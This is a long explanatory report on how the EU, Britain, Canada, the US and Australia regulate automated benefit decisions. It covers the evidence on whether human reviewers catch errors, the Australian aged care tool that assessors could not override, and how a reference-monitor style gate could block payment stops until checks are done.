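An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which had calculated a score that a bank used to refuse a loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a benefits agency whose staff stop payments based almost entirely on a risk score.

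The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before an organisation starts processing data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment covers the whole system rather than each decision, so an agency could do it carefully and still stop the wrong person's payment.

Regulators can order an organisation to stop processing data, and they can impose very large fines on companies. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22. For public bodies, each member state decides whether its regulator may impose fines. The Dutch regulator can, and it fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 over its use of nationality data in the childcare benefits affair. In 2022 it fined the authority another €3.7 million over a secret list of suspected fraudsters. Both fines were for unlawful use of data, not for breaches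 of Article 22. They came years after the harm and moved money from one part of the state to another.

### AI Act duties from December 2027

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The supplier must design such a system to log events automatically and to let a person oversee, override and stop it. The agency must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and must keep the logs for at least six months. Before first use, the agency must also assess how the system could affect fundamental rights and send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

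None of this binds benefits agencies yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date. The law firm Cooley says the new date for this kind of system is 2 December 2027, and that the delay came because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

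Public authorities may have longer for some systems. Under Article 111 of the Act, the deadline is 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use when the high-risk rules begin. An agency that brings in a new system in 2028 should not expect the extra time. Cooley lists 2030 as the new deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which seems too broad. For AI in the EU's large shared databases, such as the one that border guards and police use to look up wanted people, the deadline is 31 December 2030, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

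The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only executes rules written by people. It would therefore not have covered Robodebt's averaging, but it would cover a machine-learning risk score like the one in the Dutch affair.

For benefits, the Act requires that somebody be able to intervene, but it doesn't require anybody to do so before a payment stops. It is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The user of such a system may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and migration. EU legislators chose not to write a structural safeguard like this one for benefits, perhaps because having two people check every suspension would be very expensive.

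The Act does impose a requirement at the system level, because a public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from an EU database. The European Commission had proposed to drop registration for suppliers who decide that their own system is not high-risk after all, for example because it performs only a narrow task. Cooley reports that legislators rejected this, so those suppliers must still register, though with less paperwork. Outsiders will therefore have some chance of noticing when a supplier has classified a system too leniently.

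### Britain's safeguards after the decision

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new articles don't apply to decisions made before that date. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive approach that relies on safeguards.

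Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an agency may let a computer make a significant decision alone if the agency gives the person affected information about the decision and lets them make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The old ban on significant decisions made by a computer alone still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. That should help people claiming disability benefits, but there is an exception for decisions that the law requires or authorises if there is a substantial public interest. An agency with a clear statute behind it may well qualify. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that people were losing this protection for decisions that don't use sensitive data.

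The Act does not specify when each safeguard must happen. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), places human intervention after the decision and only at the person's request. Checking a sample of decisions on the agency's own initiative doesn't count as human intervention. The agency has a month to respond to a request, and can take two more months if the case is complex.

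Suppose a program stops the 200 a week paid to the man with the bakery wages on 15 March, and he asks for human intervention the same day. The agency can meet the ICO's deadline by answering on 15 April, after he has missed four or five payments. If it takes the full extension, he could miss about thirteen. The Act would allow the agency to warn him two weeks before the payment stops, but Article 22C doesn't require this.

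The police version of the rules includes a human check that doesn't depend on a request. The police can leave out the four safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about an automated decision would harm an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This check also comes after the decision, but it would have covered most of the people in Michigan who never appealed.

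Ministers can change much of this without a new Act if both houses of parliament approve. They can make regulations about "how and when" an agency must provide the safeguards, so they could require it to offer human intervention before a payment stops. They can also declare that certain kinds of decision count as having meaningful human involvement, which would exempt those decisions from the rules.

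If an agency ignores the safeguards, the ICO can fine it or order it to comply, and the person affected can claim compensation, but the Act does not make the decision void. A statutory code of practice should give more detail. Burges Salmon (2026) reported in the spring that the ICO was expected to publish it later in the year.

### Decisions a person signs

None of the four safeguards apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. This gives agencies a reason to describe their process that way, as HMRC did in the child benefit rollout.

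The ICO has already seen this problem among private employers. Inside Privacy reports that many described their recruitment software as supporting human decision-makers, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved. These employers apply the same legal test as benefits agencies and have the same incentive.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law on AI is patchy and that no single body coordinates its regulation. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that the committee also wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick adds that reviewers need permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view.

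An older rule may cover some of the decisions that Article 22C misses. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that British officials who rely on a computer's recommendation have a duty to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. The duty comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in a hurry, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary ordered the council to drop the plan. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers, and so lacked the information he needed to call its decision unreasonable.

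This duty is useful because it applies before the decision, and a court can quash a decision that breaches it. But it is lenient. Huq explains that the agency chooses how far to inquire, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts the standard is demanding enough for decisions that depend heavily on AI. Huq thinks it can adapt to them, because the more an official relies on the system, the more a rational decision depends on knowing whether the system works.

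The British families whose child benefit stopped in 2025 might have been able to argue that HMRC breached this duty, because it knew the limits of the travel data and had not checked its own payroll records before stopping the payments. HMRC would presumably reply that suspending the payment and asking for proof was its inquiry. A judge could reasonably accept either argument, so the duty is uncertain protection for a family that needs the money this month.

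### British transparency records

The UK government also requires central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the record describes what the tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. The requirement is government policy, not statute, so a department can run a tool without publishing a record.

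Departments were slow to comply. The policy became mandatory in early 2024, but only 33 records had been published by January 2025, according to a House of Commons Public Accounts Committee report that March. There is no complete list of the tools departments use, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. Published records contain departments' own descriptions of their human oversight, and Crick argues that departments should provide evidence for these claims.

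UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, a private member's bill from Lord Clement-Jones in the 2024–26 session, would have put impact assessments and transparency standards for public authorities into law. Such bills rarely pass without government support.

### Canada's assessment before launch

Canada puts more of its checks at the start. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including systems that apply fixed rules. Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result.

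The assessment is a questionnaire that produces two scores. Answers about the decision, the people it affects and the data determine a raw impact score, and answers about precautions, such as consulting experts and testing data quality, determine a mitigation score. If the department earns at least 80% of the possible mitigation points, the assessment reduces the impact score by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum impact score, puts the system at one of four levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

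The computer may make the decision alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. This requirement is much closer to a structural safeguard than anything in the British rules, because the human acts before the decision affects anyone.

However, mitigation points can remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. Suppose a system that ends disability payments has a raw impact score of 55%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns enough mitigation points, the score falls below 50% and the system moves to Level II, which has no such requirement. The payments still matter just as much to recipients. Better data and wider consultation may make mistakes rarer, but they don't help officials notice the mistakes that remain.

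Departments answer the assessment questions about their own systems. Systems at Level II and above need review by outside experts, which limits how generously a department can score itself. If a department skips the assessment, the Treasury Board can use its ordinary powers to discipline departments and managers. The directive does not void decisions made without the assessment, but a person could still ask a court to review one on the usual grounds, such as unfairness.

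Published assessments are the best available evidence of compliance, but there are few of them. In 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University published a register of 303 automated tools in the Canadian federal government. At the time, the government's website held fewer than 20 assessments. The true gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the register includes research projects, chatbots and other tools that make no decisions about people, and the directive generally doesn't cover systems from before April 2020. Even this rough comparison wasn't possible until researchers outside government built the register. The government launched its own public register of AI in November 2025, listing more than 400 systems.

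### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

The United States goes furthest in requiring federal agencies to switch off systems that fail. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had one year to adopt minimum practices for such uses. They must test the system and write an impact assessment before using it, monitor it afterwards, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

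If a high-impact system doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it, even if no injured person sues. Stopping the system protects everyone whose case it would have decided next, while a court order might help only the person who sued. However, stopping the system doesn't help people who have already lost money.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Small pilots can also proceed without the minimum practices if the officer certifies them. The officer must reconsider each waiver every year and report it to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary.

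This makes the waivers visible, but the same agency decides whether its system is high-impact, meets the requirements or deserves an exemption. An official who considers a slow check an unacceptable impediment may be right, or may just want to meet a deadline. The budget office can ask questions, but it has an interest in agencies using more AI because the memorandum's main purpose is to encourage that.

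Agencies also publish inventories of how they use AI. At the end of 2024, under an earlier memorandum with similar requirements, the inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. Agencies considered 227 of these likely to affect rights or safety, and the budget office gave them up to another year to meet the requirements for many of the 227. Outsiders can use the inventories to ask agencies about the listed uses, but each agency judges the risk of its own uses.

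The memorandum would not have applied to MiDAS, because a state ran it and the memorandum binds only federal agencies. MiDAS also used fixed rules, which the memorandum excludes from its definition of AI. The older Computer Matching Act does cover fixed-rule matches by federal agencies, and it requires verification for each person instead of one assessment for the whole system. If the Act covers the match, an American whose federal benefit stops after a simple comparison of two databases may therefore have better protection than one whose benefit stops because of a sophisticated model.

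### Australia's voluntary guidance

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, more than three years after the Robodebt royal commission recommended one. Instead, Parliament adds safeguards one statute at a time. The Attorney-General's Department cites a 2024 Act on a register of text-message senders as an example with a fuller set of safeguards than most. Decisions that stop people's income have fewer safeguards than that Act provides.

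Two general policies fill part of the gap. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide covers all automated decisions, but agencies are free to ignore it. The government's policy on the responsible use of AI, whose latest version took effect in December 2025, is mandatory for agencies and requires impact assessments and accountable officials. Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, points out that most government automation falls outside this policy because it applies only to AI, and cites research suggesting that not every agency follows it.

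Agencies don't reliably reveal what they automate either. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so. Nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none published guidelines or policies on its use.

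From 10 December 2026, a change to the Privacy Act will require privacy policies to describe the kinds of significant decision that a computer program makes or substantially assists. HWL Ebsworth, a law firm, notes that the wording covers any computer program, so it includes programs that apply fixed rules. The change will help people find out that an agency automates some decisions about people like them, but it won't require the agency to warn them before a particular decision takes effect.

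### The aged care tool that nobody could override

In November 2025, Australia's health department made the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for deciding how much home support an older person receives. An assessor visits the person and enters the findings, and the tool sets the funding level. Assessors could not change the result, even if they thought it was plainly wrong. Chaney says the tool may use fixed rules, in which case the AI policy would not apply to it.

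A person could ask for a review, which might take up to 90 days, but the reviewer couldn't override the program's result either. Suppose an assessor records that a woman can walk but can't safely be left alone, and the program gives that combination too little weight. She asks for a review, and a second assessor visits, agrees with every answer and enters them again, so the program gives the same result. This kind of review can correct a mistake in the answers but not one in the program's rules.

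The department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026, according to iTnews. The Ombudsman opened an investigation, and the Senate passed a bill to make the tool support the assessor's judgement instead of replacing it. By September the government had allowed some overrides, though Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) criticises them as limited to results that are "clearly incorrect".

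The process involved more human contact than most of the systems described earlier, since a trained person met every applicant before the decision. An impact assessment would count this in the process's favor, even though that person had no power over the result.

Parliament is meanwhile allowing more automation in disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for care and equipment for disabled people. A government bill in 2026 proposed letting computer programs make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. The bill would avoid the rule against fettering by authorising the program to exercise the discretion itself. In June, UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, objected that the bill left the safeguards to guidance whose content it did not specify, and removed the regular internal review by a more senior officer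 for automated decisions. The Kyabram Free Press reports that Parliament passed the changes to the scheme in August.

### The promised framework and Chaney's bill

In July 2026 the federal government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework to regulate automated decisions by federal agencies. It had accepted the royal commission's two recommendations on the subject in 2023 and consulted on them in 2024 and early 2025. In September the department was still consulting, and there was no bill.

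Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, summarises its main duties. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a significant decision, tell people when a program has affected them, and explain the result. High-risk systems would need a human override. The bill would also generally forbid agencies to automate discretion, with some exceptions, and create a public register of systems. It would cover systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI.

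These duties would probably have different legal force. Unless the bill's wording settles the point, a court would apply the *Project Blue Sky* test to each one. A ban on automating discretion limits who may exercise a power, so a court could easily find a decision that breaches it invalid. A duty to keep the register up to date looks more like the broadcasting regulator's general obligations, and breaching it would probably leave individual decisions standing. The risk assessment falls somewhere between them. A sentence in the statute could make clear whether a missing assessment voids a decision, which would matter a great deal to someone whose payment had stopped.

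The override duty would have dealt directly with the aged care tool. It would have helped less with the job-seeker cancellations, because an official is unlikely to override a result that everyone believes is correct. The risk assessment might have caught that error if it had required the agency to compare the program with the current statute, and to do so again whenever the statute changed.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman would review and audit the systems. Chaney calls independent oversight one of the most important parts of the proposal because it ensures that the rules apply in practice. But an ombudsman can usually only investigate, publish and recommend, so Services Australia was free to decline the recommendation about the Penalty Zone. An audit power would let the office see a faulty system earlier, which might have exposed the unlawful cancellations sooner. The agency would still decide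 whether to pause the system, unless the statute provided otherwise.

Chaney acknowledges in her paper that too many reviews could burden agencies, so some low-risk decisions might not need review rights. The government is unlikely to support the bill while it prepares its own, according to the Kyabram Free Press. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney warns that memories of the scandal are fading in parliament while agencies automate more decisions.

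## Does a human reviewer work as a check?

Chaney's bill, like most of the rules in force, relies on a person to check the computer's result and correct it if it is wrong. This works only if the reviewer notices the mistake and has the power to change the result.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made by a computer alone. Others require that officials remain free to depart from the computer's advice, or that human involvement be "meaningful".

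Green's first objection is that these policies assume abilities that people mostly lack. In the experiments he reviewed, people were poor judges of an algorithm's accuracy and often made the result worse when they overrode it. His second objection is that ineffective oversight is worse than none. It lets an agency justify adopting a system too unreliable to run alone by saying that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when the system fails.

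Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public would then review that evidence. This rightly puts the burden of proof on agencies, but outside reviewers can miss things too. The British board that approved HMRC's wider use of travel data didn't know that the payroll check had moved.

### Experiments on following a computer's advice

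Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a usually reliable automated aid. When the aid failed to flag events, the students using it responded correctly to about 59% of them, compared with about 97% for students who had no aid.

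Evidence from government is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants decided about a teacher's contract after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, one of which involved 1,345 civil servants. But they may have deferred too much to both, so this doesn't show that they checked the advice well.

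Their second experiment, with 904 participants, found that people were more willing to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, regardless of who gave it. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect that the childcare benefits affair, then in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade as officials forget the scandal.

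In 2025 Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. These were private-sector decisions, but benefits agencies hope that reviewers will catch the same kind of fault.

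Other studies find that human judgement does help. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse.

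In Allegheny County, a technical fault gave some families wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff who screened calls were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could often tell that a score didn't fit.

Skill varies a great deal between reviewers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that about 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. An agency that only counts overrides can't tell these two groups apart.

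Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better at the task than the AI. A benefits official is most likely to have that advantage when they have information the program lacks, for instance after calling an employer.

### Polish job centres

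From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk entered the answers to 24 questions, the program calculated the profile, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks changed 0.58% of profiles. Its explanations for the low rate included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and trust in the computer's objectivity.

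Nobody knows how many of the profiles were wrong. If 5% were, clerks corrected at most 12% of the mistakes, even if every change was an improvement. If the program was almost always right, an override rate of 0.58% could reflect careful work. The clerks also typed in the answers, so one who disliked a profile could have entered different answers without this counting as an override. Still, the reported reasons suggest that review was weak. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

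### Australia's aged care tool

The Polish clerks had a power they rarely used. Australia's aged care assessors lost theirs shortly before their new tool began deciding funding.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the Integrated Assessment Tool as a rules-based algorithm. In an October 2025 email, released in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official explains that the tool has three layers. The first two, which cover what a person can do and how far their needs are already met, appear in the Aged Care Rules. The third adjusts for complicating factors using regression equations that are not in the rules.

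The department tested the questions on 22,002 people in 2023. Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed the trial data, noted that an official might still make the final funding decision and treated that as an important limit on their opinion. Their brief did not include judging whether the system was good enough to use without the official. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine anyone's funding.

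According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*, a Senate inquiry later heard that the government chose to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had nevertheless promised assessors an override. The manual ruled out an override, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing scheduled its release for 31 October 2025, the day before the new system started. Lynda Henderson, who had served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026).

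The software kept an override function for a few other outcomes, such as end-of-life care. Anyone who used it had to give a reason, which wasn't required for accepting the result. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise unauthorised ones with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. An arrangement like this makes it easier to agree than to disagree, so an agency that finds few overrides may wrongly conclude that its staff approve of the results.

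The department's main argument for a binding result was fairness. It argued that funding is limited and that people with the same needs should get the same support whichever assessor visits them. Consistency is an advantage, because experienced assessors can disagree about the same person. But a binding result also repeats any mistake for everyone with the same answers. The tool draws on 11 clinical measures, and Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* warns that their error rates compound when an algorithm combines them.

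The legal basis for the ban on overrides was also disputed. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, noted that the guidance cited rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules for the ban, although the rule doesn't mention overriding. The department replied, in effect, that the rule sets exact criteria for each level and so doesn't allow a different result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result.

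### Complaints about the aged care results

Liao counts 989 requests for review after November 2025 (iTnews reported 834), compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606. It confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of those 224. Most of the others ended because the person withdrew or had no legal standing.

That doesn't give an error rate for the tool, because people with poor results are the most likely to ask. Since reviewers could not overrule the program either, many of the changes presumably came from new or corrected answers. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers benefit from higher funding, but they also see what happens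 to people who get too little.

The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department suggested wrong results came from the people entering the answers. Some surely did, but the department's response is very close to what Green predicted, except that these assessors didn't make the final decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

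### The Senate and the Ombudsman step in

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor party opposed. The bill would let assessors change results they judged wrong, require letters to explain the tool's part in the decision, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment. The minister, Sam Rae, said this would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls these figures unsubstantiated. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

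Rae proposed a narrower change that would let the official who issues the decision refer an unusual case to the head of the department, who could then decide it personally. In August the Senate passed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), but such a motion doesn't bind the government.

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", whereas the official who wrote the October 2025 email had said that experts could examine the algorithm because it wasn't a black box. Both descriptions are fair. People inside the department could read the equations, but the department published information about the algorithm only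 in October 2026, and the Ombudsman was not sure that outsiders could reproduce results from that information.

The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically right, so the rate of wrong results is still unknown. The department pointed to its trials and to more than 200,000 later assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

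The Ombudsman recommended a law letting the officials who issue decisions replace the tool's result when it is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. In 2026 the government promised a limited override, a review route for exceptional cases. It is expected to begin in January 2027, more than a year after the tool became compulsory. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that a Senate committee has since called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool.

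The government's route is better than none, but it moves the decision away from the person who has met the applicant. The assessor can report that a woman isn't safe alone, but someone else must then refer her case, and a third person must agree. The route would check the decision before it takes effect only if the official could hold it back in the meantime, and if the low funding level applies first, the route is just another appeal.

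### The planned disability tool

According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards a similar arrangement, in which a program generates a budget after someone assesses a disabled person's needs. It could be stricter than the aged care system in one respect. Under the arrangements Chaney describes, even a tribunal conducting a merits review could only order a new assessment and have the answers put through the tool again, so it could not correct a wrong formula either. And because parliament has allowed programs in this scheme to exercise discretion, a disabled person could find it harder to argue that an official should have considered their circumstances.

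### Meaningful involvement and the duty to inquire

Under Article 22A of the UK's data protection law, a decision is automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning a computer's evaluation of the person. European regulators defined meaningful involvement more practically in guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, adopted in 2018. The review must be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

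Australia's aged care assessors spent hours with people but would fail the first part of that test, because they couldn't change the result. HMRC's temporary staff would do badly on the second part, because they suspended child benefit before anyone checked the payroll records.

For decisions with meaningful human involvement, Huq relies on the duty to inquire from the Tameside schools case. In that case, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

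An invented case shows how this might apply to a computer's advice. A council officer has to decide whether a tenant has left her flat for good, and a program gives her a score of 87 out of 100 for "risk of fraud". Besides whether 87 is a high score, the officer should know whether the tool is suitable for this decision, since a score built to find undeclared income may be of very little use in judging where someone lives. The officer should also know whether the tool is reliable, for instance how many earlier tenants with scores above 80 turned out to have left.

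Huq also cites a 2019 Court of Appeal ruling that an official with wider discretion has more need of the relevant information. This makes the duty most useful for difficult judgements, where officials are also most tempted to rely on a score. But an officer can't work out a tool's error rate from one file, so someone in the agency has to test the tool on the agency's own cases and give officers the results. Because the courts are so lenient, the duty supports a good review process but doesn't guarantee one.

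### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer must first be able to change the result without being penalised. The staff in Allegheny County could depart from a wrong score, while an aged care assessor who spotted an equally obvious mistake had to accept it. Agencies also should not require reasons only from reviewers who disagree with the computer. In a 2000 follow-up to their cockpit study, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Requiring a short reason for every adverse decision would make officials equally accountable whether they agree or disagree with the computer.

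The reviewer also needs evidence beyond what the automated system used. The excuse check in Australia's job-seeker program and the payroll check in HMRC's pilot both worked because they gave staff a second source that could contradict the system's data. Staff didn't need unusual skill at judging algorithms.

The order of work also matters, because officials who see the computer's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to make 199 people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them make their own decision before seeing it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective ones least.

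In a smaller study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), however, those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a judgement first makes the reviewer's opinion independent of the AI, but somebody still has to resolve disagreements well. A second official could do that by looking at the evidence on both sides.

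Careful review takes time. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people given longer to decide were less anchored to an AI's wrong suggestion. Polish clerks reportedly lacked the time to question a profile. An official who spent ten seconds on each answer to HMRC's 70-question letter would need nearly twelve minutes for one reply, before checking anything. Dividing the hours available for review by the number of files quickly shows whether a promised review is possible.

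Even a reviewer with plenty of time may stop looking if mistakes are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports counter this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A benefits agency could plant cases with known mistakes among the real files, as long as the software prevents those decisions from taking effect.

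There is some evidence that letting people see an automated aid fail during training helps. In a process-control simulation with 24 participants, Jennifer Bahner and colleagues (2008) showed some trainees occasional failures of the aid. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

Planted cases also let an agency estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss. Suppose it plants 200 wrong cases and reviewers catch 120, or 60%. If they also correct 90 real mistakes in the same period, there were probably about 150 real mistakes, and reviewers missed about 60 of them. The estimate works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones and whoever plants them knows the right answer, which neither agency did in the job-seeker program.

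## How can software refuse to act until a check is done?

Even a careful review cannot protect people if their payments can stop before it takes place. Computer security engineers have worked on a similar problem for more than fifty years, because they often need to keep a program from acting until another component confirms that it may.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The danger was that one of them would write a program to take over the machine and read everything on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a "reference monitor" to prevent this. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

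- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt.
- It is small enough for people to test and analyse completely.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, suspended the memory checks for much of its own work. Anderson counts any program that escapes the check as part of the security mechanism, so people have to test it as thoroughly as the rest of the mechanism. With its supporting software, GCOS III ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

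In a benefits agency, the action to control is stopping or cutting a payment. The payment system is the natural place for the gate, because a decision can't affect anyone's money without going through it. The gate can be small because it only checks that certain proofs exist and agree with one another, and doesn't work out who qualifies. Even if the program that calculates entitlement contained as many wrong rules as Colorado's did, the gate would still prevent the agency from stopping a payment without a verification.

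Covering every attempt is the hardest requirement to meet. An official can stop a payment by issuing a stop order, closing the case, setting the weekly rate to zero, deleting the bank details or recording a death. Agencies easily overlook some of these routes. When DEWR paused its unlawful cancellations in July 2024, automatic cancellations under another section continued for almost three more months. A gate that checks only for stop orders would likewise miss the other routes. A safer gate compares each payment with the previous one and requires an accepted order for any reduction, whatever caused it.

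Anderson saw little chance of making a system secure if its designers had not planned for security from the start, which is discouraging for agencies with decades-old software. But the Air Force was worried about skilled attackers, while a benefits gate mainly has to withstand faulty programs and officials in a hurry. A new component in front of an old payment system would probably be good enough for that.

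### What blocking can guarantee

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Because the monitor has no information about future steps, it can enforce a rule only if the steps so far show that the next one would break it, and if no later step could repair the breach. This limits it to rules of the form "this never happens", which computer scientists call safety properties.

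"No suspension without prior notice" is such a rule. If a stop order arrives and no notice is on record, the gate can refuse the order, because a letter sent the following week would not make the suspension lawful. "Every appeal is decided" is different because an official could still decide an appeal tomorrow, however long it has waited, so the rule is never definitely broken. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

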